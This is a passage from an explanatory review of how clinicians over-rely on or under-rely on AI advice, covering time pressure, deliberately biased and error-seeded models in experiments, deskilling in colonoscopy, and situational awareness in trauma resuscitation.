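Rosbach and colleagues expected a countdown to make automation bias both more frequent and more severe. Experts estimated the share of tumor cells, and an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without AI gave a wrong estimate after wrong advice. Half of the 560 estimates were made under a countdown, and they accounted for 19 of the 38 cases.

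Like Goddard's 5.2%, this 7% is a share of all decisions. It may also include reversals that the AI didn't cause. An expert could estimate 27% one day and 23% two weeks later without any advice, and no comparison group repeated the task unaided to measure how often this happens.

The equal counts don't rule out an effect of time pressure. Even assuming the estimates are independent, the data are compatible with a rise or fall of about four percentage points. The bias could be noticeably more common under pressure, and an experiment of this size might not detect it.

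The evidence that time pressure makes automation bias more severe is weak. In cases of automation bias, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure appeared to worsen the bias, but they report only descriptive statistics because they had so few cases. The errors varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of about 21 and 17 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 8 points between two groups of 19 cases.

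The 2026 analysis provides firmer evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. If the two estimates were 20 points apart, this shift would move the final answer about 1.4 points closer to the AI's.

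That change is small, and it may have been sensible, because people whose own judgment gets worse under pressure have a reason to rely more on advice. When the experts worked alone, their average error rose from 13.6 points without the countdown to 15.3 with it. When they had the AI's help, it rose from 11.7 to 12.2.

#### When the advice comes first

Experiments with lay participants help explain when time pressure makes people rely more on AI. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The workers first practiced on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then made 36 predictions, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each, and saw the AI's answer from the start.

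In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. The workers rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time therefore helped people reject bad advice when they knew enough to recognize it.

Rastogi and colleagues describe this kind of decision with a formula. Applied to the motorcyclist, it would be:

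odds of major bleeding = (prior odds)^γ × (strength of the findings)^α × (strength of the AI output)^β

The strength of a piece of evidence is how much more likely it is if the patient is bleeding heavily than if he is not. The exponents α, β and γ all equal 1 for a clinician who weighs everything correctly, and β is greater than 1 for a clinician who anchors on the AI.

Suppose the leader starts with even odds, the patient's findings favor major bleeding by 3 to 1, and a low AI score counts against it by 2 to 1. The correct odds are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. If she gives the score too much weight, with β = 2, the probability falls to 43%. If she weighs the score correctly but has no time to take in the findings, so that α = 0.5, it falls to 46%. In both cases she thinks major bleeding is less likely than not, but she trusts the tool too much only in the first. An experiment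 that records only how often people agree with an AI can't distinguish these cases.

#### When the person's own judgment comes first

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, answering on their own before they saw the AI's suggestion. Participants with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI, while those with less time tended to keep their first answer. The effect of limiting the time for the first answer depended on the task.

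Mastrianni and colleagues point out that anchoring could explain both this result and that of Rastogi and colleagues. People under pressure stay close to whichever answer came first, which was the AI's in one experiment and their own in the other. The pathology experiment also fits this pattern. Its experts had made their own estimates at least two weeks earlier, so the AI's figure was probably the first they considered in the second round, and the countdown increased its influence.

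*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) directly compared people who saw an AI recommendation and explanation before deciding with people who saw them after giving a first answer. Other participants had no AI or a mixture. All were lay people, who used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens.

In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure over-relied on the AI more and answered faster when its recommendation came first than in the other arrangements. People without time pressure did not show this difference. Mastrianni and colleagues report that accuracy under pressure was similar across the types of support, so people who saw the recommendation first answered faster without an obvious loss of accuracy.

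An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, gave mixed results. Each participant worked in four five-minute blocks, with a timer in alternate blocks. People behaved differently once the timer was introduced, but did not change back when it was removed. In both experiments, people who over-relied more in the first half also tended to do so in the second, which suggests that some people are more inclined to over-rely than others.

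Older research on time pressure also conflicts. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

#### In the resuscitation room

If anchoring works the same way in trauma care, time pressure could push a leader toward either over-reliance or under-reliance. If the crew's readings produce a low bleeding score before the motorcyclist arrives, the leader sees the score first, and time pressure would make her less likely to move away from it. If she examines him before the score appears, time pressure would make her more likely to keep her own view. That would protect her from a wrong score, but would lead to under-reliance if she had missed bleeding that the score correctly identified.

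The effect of time pressure may not be the same size among trauma clinicians. The lay participants had no expertise in their tasks and no patient in front of them, while trauma leaders train to make dangerous decisions quickly. Rosbach and colleagues studied experts, but they acknowledge that a countdown differs from the pressure of a pathologist's workload and that estimating tumor cells lacks the immediate life-or-death stakes of some other specialties. Mastrianni and colleagues tested trauma clinicians under a time limit, but they designed the study to compare types of AI support and did not compare limited with unlimited time.

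### How well the causes are supported

The effort of checking is the best-supported cause of over-reliance, with evidence from both the review and the prescribing experiment that measured how much people checked. Divided attention is well supported as a cause of complacency, but less so as a cause of acting on wrong advice. Inexperience has reasonable evidence, mostly from doctors reading images. Trust learned from correct outputs is a plausible cause and has some support from lay users. The idea that an exact number persuades more than a vague one is still a guess.

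None of these experiments varied any of the five causes among trauma clinicians. Time pressure seems to increase reliance on advice that comes first, but it can reduce reliance when people have already formed their own judgment, so it does not always make automation bias worse. A hospital that wants to predict how a bleeding score will affect its trauma leaders therefore needs to know when the score will appear, as well as how rushed they will be.

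## What AI advice does to independent judgment

A team leader is more likely to catch an AI tool's mistake if she judges the patient independently. If the motorcyclist gets a low bleeding score because someone typed in the wrong heart rate, a team leader who knows his pelvis is unstable can still order blood. But if she adopts the tool's answer as her own, he has no second opinion, even though she appears to have given one.

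### Two opinions or one

In a hypothetical example, a clinician misses 20% of patients who are bleeding heavily, an AI tool misses 15%, and their errors are independent. If the team treats a patient when either one detects heavy bleeding, only the 3% of these patients whom both miss go untreated (0.20 × 0.15).

Now suppose the clinician drops her own assessment in half of the cases and follows the tool. In those cases the pair misses 15% of bleeding patients, and in the rest it still misses 3%, for an average of 9%. If she always follows the tool, the pair misses 15%, five times as many as with two separate opinions, even though the tool is no less accurate and she is no less skilled.

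A hospital might not notice the problem, because a clinician who always defers to the tool still misses fewer patients than she did before it arrived (15% instead of 20%). A before-and-after comparison would show this improvement of 5 percentage points, but not that an improvement of 17 points was possible.

Treating patients whenever either the clinician or the tool suspects heavy bleeding also increases the number of false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are bleeding heavily and that, among the other 900, the clinician wrongly suspects heavy bleeding in 10% and the tool in 20%, with their errors again independent.

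| | Bleeding patients missed (of 100) | Other patients treated needlessly (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 20 | 90 |
| Clinician always defers to the tool | 15 | 180 |
| Clinician defers in half of cases | 9 | 216 |
| Either signal triggers treatment, no deference | 3 | 252 |

With two separate opinions, 12 fewer patients have a missed bleed than with complete deference, but 72 more get treatment they don't need. Most leaders would probably accept that trade-off if the treatment is a first unit of blood, but they might not if it is opening the abdomen.

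It is also optimistic to assume that clinicians and tools make independent errors. Both rely on heart rate and blood pressure, which can look normal in a young patient who is bleeding. If the tool missed half of the patients the clinician missed, the pair would miss 10% without any deference, and complete deference would add only 5 percentage points instead of 12. The large transfusion model may share clinicians' errors because it learned from past doctors' decisions. A leader can therefore form her judgment entirely from the patient's findings and still make the same error as the tool.

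### How often doctors repeat the tool's misses

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a breast-screening experiment that measured something close to the deference in the example. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 mammogram examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If a reader either judged as usual or deferred completely in each case, this drop would correspond to deferring in about 45% of those cases (1 − 39/71).

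That conversion is rough, and the study had only ten readers. The researchers also put more AI errors in the test set than a screening clinic would see. But when the AI marked nothing, the readers caught far fewer cancers than they did unaided, even though it had given them no wrong recommendation.

AI can have a large overall benefit even when clinicians over-rely on it in this way. The same review describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. The AI evidently helped readers find more cancers than any over-reliance caused them to miss. The trial did not set out to measure how many more they would have found by judging each image independently,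 so that number is unknown.

### Biased advice with an explanation

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI tool's advice helps clinicians see when it is wrong, in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with an AI model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist.

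Some predictions came from a standard model. Others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a colored overlay showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* puts accuracy without AI at about 73%. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points, were:

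| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the loss of diagnostic accuracy from biased predictions by only 2.2 points, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers had tried to make the bias obvious. For the model that relied on age, the heatmap highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

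One reason they didn't may be that a clinician has to know how to read a heatmap before she can object to it. Two-thirds of the participants were also unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope. A bleeding tool could give a simpler explanation, such as "low risk because heart rate is 75", which a leader could quickly check against the monitor. Jabbour's result is weak evidence about explanations like that.

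Without heatmaps, it would take the gain from about four of the standard model's predictions to offset the loss from one of a biased model's (4 × 2.9 = 11.6). The loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. A model that predicts pneumonia in everyone over 80 would lead to that kind of error. The equivalent error in trauma is an unnecessary transfusion, so the experiment is weaker evidence about missed bleeding.

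The clinicians answered a web survey and were younger than average. Their baseline also came from different cases than those with the biased advice, so it is impossible to tell which correct judgments the advice overturned.

### Is it the machine?

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A general tendency to defer to advice, whatever its source, may therefore explain most of the loss of accuracy.

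Hospitals buying a tool have reason for concern, because a flawed bleeding score in wide use would give the same wrong advice in every trauma center that installed it, whereas a colleague's mistaken belief about beta blockers affects the patients he sees.

Studies of other doctors and tools find an effect in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with incorrect AI advice than without AI. The review also reports that correct advice multiplied the probability of an accurate decision by ten. This is probably an odds ratio, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

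There is less evidence from real patients than from survey experiments, where errors did not affect anyone's care. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. Some of those clinicians might have misread the tracing anyway, so the computer misled them in at most a quarter of cases.

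### Flawed advice from a language model

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, is an AI system that produces text in response to written requests. Its advice reads like a confident colleague's note, which might make errors harder to spot. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied how much automation bias physicians show when they use these models.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave 22 physicians recommendations without errors and gave the other 22 recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Reading the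 recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians who did not know each participant's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

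These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors caused the entire drop, it was about 28 points in the three affected cases. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger, since some physicians never opened it.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point difference came from good advice improving one group's performance and how much from bad advice worsening the other's. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial also can't show that training in AI is useless, because every participant had been trained and untrained physicians might have done worse. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the age of the model has less bearing on the result. A newer model might make such errors less often, but a physician would still have to recognize them.

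#### When good advice does not help

In an earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases and either conventional references alone or the same references plus GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 did not score significantly higher than those without it, with medians of 76% and 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they tested neither explanation. If the second explanation is right, the main problem in that trial was under-reliance. The form of the advice may also explain part of the contrast with Pakistan, where physicians could read ready-made recommendations. A bleeding score on a trauma monitor is more like those recommendations because it appears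 without anyone asking a question.

#### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a newer trial with a similar design. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

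Each recommendation's rating was the average of ratings from three different language models, so the warning can help only if those models don't share the error. They may easily recognize a mistake that a researcher has inserted into otherwise sound advice. But a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself could come from a gap in the medical texts that all of the models trained on, in which case the light might still be green. The warning would therefore probably work less well against natural errors than it did in the trial.

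### A swayed decision and a lost skill

In all of these experiments, the harm might last only while the doctor is using the tool. Lasting loss of skill, often called deskilling, means that she performs worse without the tool than she did before she started using it. Researchers can detect this only by measuring her unaided performance before and after a period of use.

In the invented example, deskilling would cause harm even if the clinician never deferred to the tool. If her own miss rate rose from 20% to 30%, she and the tool together would miss 4.5% of bleeding patients instead of 3%. When the tool was offline, she would miss 30%.

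#### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. This raises the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI at four Polish centers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors' adenoma detection rate was 28.4% in the three months before the centers introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a difference remained after adjustment for other factors.

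This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall in detection. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may already have been declining. If doctors chose which patients to examine with AI, the patients left for ordinary colonoscopy could have had fewer adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, advises caution in interpreting the result.

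*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes the fall in adenoma detection as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy and treats the study as a real-world demonstration of deskilling. But a detection rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. Even if accuracy did decline, doctors may have been looking less carefully while AI was available for other patients, and that would be far easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

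#### What happened when the AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

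| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using the AI. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided performance fell. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so both results could be right if the effect fades after doctors stop using AI.

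Two other explanations could reconcile them. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If they paid it little attention, they are unlikely to have become dependent on it. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss a decline limited to detecting those.

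A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Among the inexperienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. They had also gained about 17 months of practice as a group between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

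Pedersen and colleagues also describe a Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which detection without AI did not decline over the three years after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving, while those who found few did not change. Because the study ran for so long, ordinary learning again makes the results hard to interpret. The colonoscopy studies leave deskilling possible but unproven, and the 2026 results make a large, permanent loss less likely than it appeared from the Polish figures alone.

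### From other specialties to trauma

The case for expecting the same harm in trauma care is an argument by analogy:

1. Wrong AI advice makes doctors in other specialties less accurate.
2. Trauma clinicians do a similar task.
3. They respond to advice as those doctors do.
4. Their tools give similar advice and fail in similar ways.
5. They have a similar amount of time.
6. Wrong AI advice will therefore make trauma clinicians less accurate too.

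There is solid experimental evidence that wrong AI advice can reduce the accuracy of radiologists, hospital physicians and others, including pathologists estimating tumor cells. However, most of these studies used errors that researchers had inserted deliberately. Real tools tend to fail on patients who are also hard for clinicians to assess, so clinicians have fewer correct judgments to give up when the tool is wrong.

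How closely trauma work resembles the tasks studied depends on the decision. A radiologist checking a trauma patient's CT after AI has flagged some scans and not others is doing almost the same work as the mammogram readers. The analogy is much weaker for a leader deciding about a transfusion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of language models have used written cases or structured tasks. The patient in a written case doesn't get worse while the doctor thinks, but the motorcyclist's blood pressure may drop two minutes after a reassuring score and expose the error. A leader who missed the drop would do more harm than a survey participant could.

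In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, intensive-care doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they reviewed data, examined a mannequin and prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for the next hour. The doctors received both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. This task resembles a decision about transfusion far more than reading a mammogram does, although sepsis usually allows more time than a torn spleen.

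Trauma clinicians probably respond to advice as other doctors do. The effect has appeared in junior and senior doctors, in several countries and specialties, and with advice from people as well as machines. Trauma training is unlikely to remove it completely. But most experiments tested doctors working alone, while a trauma leader has a team. A nurse might point out that the score doesn't fit the patient. The whole team might also relax after seeing the same low score, in which case their judgments would again not be independent of one another.

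The tools differ more from those used in trauma care. Jabbour's models rated the likelihood of three diagnoses, and ChatGPT wrote recommendations, while many trauma tools give the probability of a single event. Errors were also frequent in the language-model trial, where half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong. A tool that is wrong for one patient in 20 gives clinicians fewer wrong answers to follow but also less reason to stay alert, so the experiments could overstate or understate the chance that a leader follows any particular error.

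The analogy is weakest on time. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, about half of what remains of the motorcyclist's golden hour when he reaches the hospital. According to AuntMinnieEurope, an editorial accompanying Jabbour's study predicted that time pressure would compound errors from automation bias. The experiments with time limits only partly support that prediction, because pressure can also make people stick to a judgment they formed before the advice arrived.

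Wrong advice would therefore probably sway some trauma clinicians, but the analogy isn't enough to estimate how often. It would be a mistake to use the 11 points from Jabbour or the 14 from the language-model trial as an estimate for the resuscitation room. Only experiments with trauma clinicians can provide that number, and few have been done.

Lasting loss of skill from using AI has not been established in trauma care, and it cannot be inferred from other specialties because they have not established it either. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, call the erosion of manual skill by AI a plausible hazard in cardiac surgery but not a demonstrated one. In emergency medicine, the specialty closest to trauma care, some of the warnings about trainees accepting AI answers too early come from opinion papers and surveys,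 according to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*.

Trauma also differs from colonoscopy in how often doctors practice. An endoscopist may do several examinations a day, while a trauma leader may go weeks without a patient who needs a massive transfusion. Doctors who use a tool less often have less chance to become dependent on it, but each case they handle with it takes away one of their few chances to practice without it. Velicki and colleagues recommend measuring unaided competence directly and including wrong prompts and device failures in simulation. A trauma center could measure unaided competence before it installs a bleeding score and again a year later with the score switched off.

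## What AI advice does to situational awareness

A team leader can reason independently and still be wrong because her understanding of the patient's condition is ten minutes out of date. AI advice could therefore do harm by changing which evidence reaches her and when, even if it doesn't change how she weighs that evidence.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

The usual account of situational awareness, by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. Perception is noticing the facts that matter. The team leader perceives that the motorcyclist's systolic pressure has dropped from 95 to 84 and that his hands are cold. Comprehension is understanding what those facts mean together, in this case that the motorcyclist is losing blood faster than the team is replacing it. Projection is anticipating what comes next. The leader anticipates that if the motorcyclist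 goes to the CT scanner now, his heart may stop there, away from the operating table.

People can fail at any level. A leader who never hears about the cold hands can't take them into account. A new doctor may read every number off the monitor without recognizing shock. A more experienced doctor may recognize it but forget that the blood bank needs ten minutes to deliver.

A bleeding score estimates the chance that the patient will need a transfusion, which is a projection and so comes near the end of this sequence. The leader can accept it without having perceived or understood the findings behind it. This saves time when the score is right, but if the patient's condition changes, a leader who has only the projection lacks the understanding needed to revise it.

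### One leader's picture and the team's

During a resuscitation, each team member sees only part of what is happening. The nurse placing a drip feels that the patient's hand is cold, the doctor at his head hears his answers getting slower, and the leader watches the monitor from a few steps back. The team's shared knowledge depends on what each person notices and how much of it they say aloud.

Suppose a researcher tests two three-person teams on six facts, and each person knows four. In the first team, all three members know the same four facts, so nobody knows the other two. In the second, no two members are missing the same fact, so at least two people know each one. Both teams have an average score of 67%, but only the second can put together all six facts by talking. A screen that everyone reads could push a team toward the first pattern if people learn what it shows and stop looking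 for other information.

Decision support can change how a team talks. In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues put 14 teams of one anesthesiologist and one nurse through a simulated malignant hyperthermia crisis, a life-threatening reaction during general anesthesia. Half of the teams used a prototype decision-support system. Wolf and colleagues concluded from video recordings of the conversations that the system made decision-making more uniform, gave nurses more influence and created friction between analytical and intuitive thinking. A nurse with more influence may be more willing to mention a sign such as a cold hand. More uniform decision-making may stop a team from skipping a step, but it may also make it less likely that someone thinks of a different explanation.

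The closest work on trauma teams is *Beyond Decision Making* (Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed videos of 12 pediatric trauma resuscitations and reanalyzed 27 interviews with trauma team members. It used actor-network theory, in which objects such as monitors and checklists shape what happens, as people do. It found that agency, the capacity to act and decide, can shift within the team during an emergency. A system that advises only the leader may therefore not reach whoever is making the decision at that moment.

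The same study compares AI decision support with the arrival of clinical practice guidelines. It suggests that AI support may influence clinicians' training and their "clinical gaze", roughly what they learn to look for in a patient. This change in perception would be slow, so a single simulation would not detect it. The suggestion is reasonable, but the clinicians were considering how future systems should be designed, and the study did not measure the effect.

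### Freezing a simulation to ask questions

Researchers can't observe awareness directly. The scoping review *Shared Situational Awareness within the Hospital Emergency Context* reports that in simulated hospital emergencies they most often measure it with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze the simulation, ask the participants questions and compare the answers with the state of the scenario at that moment. The scenarios in the review include a pedestrian hit by a car and a construction worker who has fallen six meters from a scaffold. Some researchers instead use behavioral markers, with observers rating what the participants visibly do.

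Experts write the questions by identifying the main goals of the task and then working out what a person has to know to reach them (*Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness*, a randomized study of intensive-care teams). For a bleeding patient, a perception question might be "What is his heart rate now?", a comprehension question might be "What is the most likely source of the bleeding?", and a projection question might be "What will happen to his blood pressure in the next five minutes if nobody acts?"

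A pilot study in Iran, *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness*, used the technique to compare two ways of training people to manage trauma despite interruptions. Its questionnaire had seven items on perception, four on comprehension and six on projection. The researchers froze the scenario 3, 7 and 11 minutes into a 14-minute session, which included the pauses and about 8 minutes of action. Each pause therefore lasted about two minutes, and participants answered after roughly 3, 5 and 7 minutes of treating the patient.

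A total score from a questionnaire like this could hide the effect of an AI tool. A participant who got all four comprehension items wrong and everything else right would score 13 out of 17, or 76%. If a tool helped people notice numbers but discouraged them from working out what the numbers meant, the total might not change. Researchers testing a trauma tool would need to report scores for each level of situational awareness separately.

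The technique also affects the awareness it measures, since a question about the patient's skin at the first freeze may prompt a participant to check it before the second. It can be used only in simulations, because clinicians cannot pause a real resuscitation.

SAGAT works for teams as well as individuals. Coolen, Draaisma and Loeffen (2019), in *Measuring situation awareness and team effectiveness in pediatric acute care*, used it to study how awareness related to team effectiveness in 24 teams of two nurses, a resident and a consultant during three simulated emergencies. The trial planned in *Impact of a shared decision-making mHealth tool on caregivers' team situational awareness* adapts their questions to test a shared app during simulated resuscitation of children, with situational awareness as the main outcome. A test of a trauma AI tool could follow much the same plan.

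### Where doctors look

The simplest way for a tool to reduce a team leader's awareness is to draw their gaze from the patient to a risk display. The best available eye-tracking evidence comes from the simulation in which intensive-care doctors treated sepsis with safe and unsafe AI recommendations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the gaze of 19 of the doctors. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reported the decisions of all 38. The doctors saw the AI recommendation on a large screen only after choosing drug doses, and could then change the doses.

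The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. But the doctors did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor when the recommendation was unsafe. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the doctors did not go back to the patient's data to find out why the advice might be wrong.

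That may have been sensible, since they had just reviewed the data and based a decision on it. The same habit would be more dangerous in a resuscitation, where the data could have changed in the meantime.

Nagendran and colleagues also compared how much the doctors looked at each object with how much they would have looked at it by chance, given how much of their view it filled.

| | Gaze compared with chance |
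|---|---|
| Vital-signs monitor | 12.5 times |
| AI screen | 6.5 times |
| Paper chart | 1.6 times |
| Patient mannequin | 1.3 times |

The AI screen got a lot of attention, but less than the monitor relative to its size. The doctors also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI displays as at the ordinary clinical sources (23.7 against 12.0 blinks a minute), which may mean that they concentrated less on the AI displays. Attention to the mannequin, relative to its size, was not significantly above chance. This would be a concern in trauma, where pallor and confusion show first in the patient, but doctors have less reason to look at a mannequin than at a person.

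Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice also includes cases where doctors did not stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion.

A researcher playing the bedside nurse also made as many as three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about an unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, had decided to reject the recommendation but then accepted it. A bedside colleague can therefore persuade a doctor to accept a system's error, as well as help catch it.

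The experiment can't show whether an AI screen reduces awareness, because every doctor had one. The recommendation also appeared only after the doctor had finished assessing the patient, so it could not interrupt the assessment. Gaze is an incomplete measure even of perception, because a person can look at a falling number without taking it in. The doctors were under no time pressure and made one treatment decision for each patient, whereas a trauma leader has to keep updating treatment decisions.

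### Missing findings and old readings

A tool can also narrow awareness by leaving information out. A score based on age, heart rate and blood pressure does not include pallor, a cold hand or a relative's remark that the patient takes blood thinners. The leader can notice these things herself, but if she treats the score as a summary of the whole patient, she may assume that it already includes them.

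Readings also go out of date unless someone enters new values or the system takes them from the monitor. In their work on displays for pediatric trauma, Mastrianni and colleagues identify timing as a barrier to using recommendations in emergencies, because patient information is uncertain and keeps changing. An early recommendation may soon be wrong, and a late one may come after the team has acted.

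Clinicians hold on to old information even when they don't use AI. In *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology*, Boitor, Surcel and colleagues (2026) describe tunneling as a state in which attention fixes on one feature and filters out others that may matter. They count keeping an outdated picture of a deteriorating patient among its most dangerous forms. A leader in this state may make less use of what her colleagues have seen, and junior staff may hesitate to contradict her. The review concerns obstetrics, but heavy bleeding is one of its examples, and a trauma leader could easily fix on an old risk score.

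### Watching instead of doing

The concern about passive monitoring is much older than trauma AI. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the human operator with the tasks that could not be automated and the exhausting work of monitoring. The operator no longer practices the ordinary work but still has to step in when something rare and serious goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that operators therefore need more training than they did before automation.

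In trauma care, a team leader who relies on an AI alarm to detect bleeding might stop tracking the patient's blood pressure herself. If the alarm then failed, she would have to work out what had been happening when she had the least time to do it.

However, Bainbridge's argument only partly fits a resuscitation. A team that uses a bleeding score still has to examine the patient, give him blood and call the surgeon, and this work keeps them informed. The argument is stronger for intensive care after surgery, where an alarm may monitor a patient for hours while the staff look after others.

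### A low score from an early blood pressure

Suppose a van knocks a 24-year-old man off his bicycle and his spleen starts to bleed. At the roadside his heart rate is 88 and his systolic pressure is still 118, because a healthy young body can keep its blood pressure up for a while by narrowing the blood vessels. From these readings, an AI tool estimates a 5% risk of major bleeding. It will sound an alert if the risk reaches 30%, but nobody has connected it to the hospital's monitor, so the estimate never changes.

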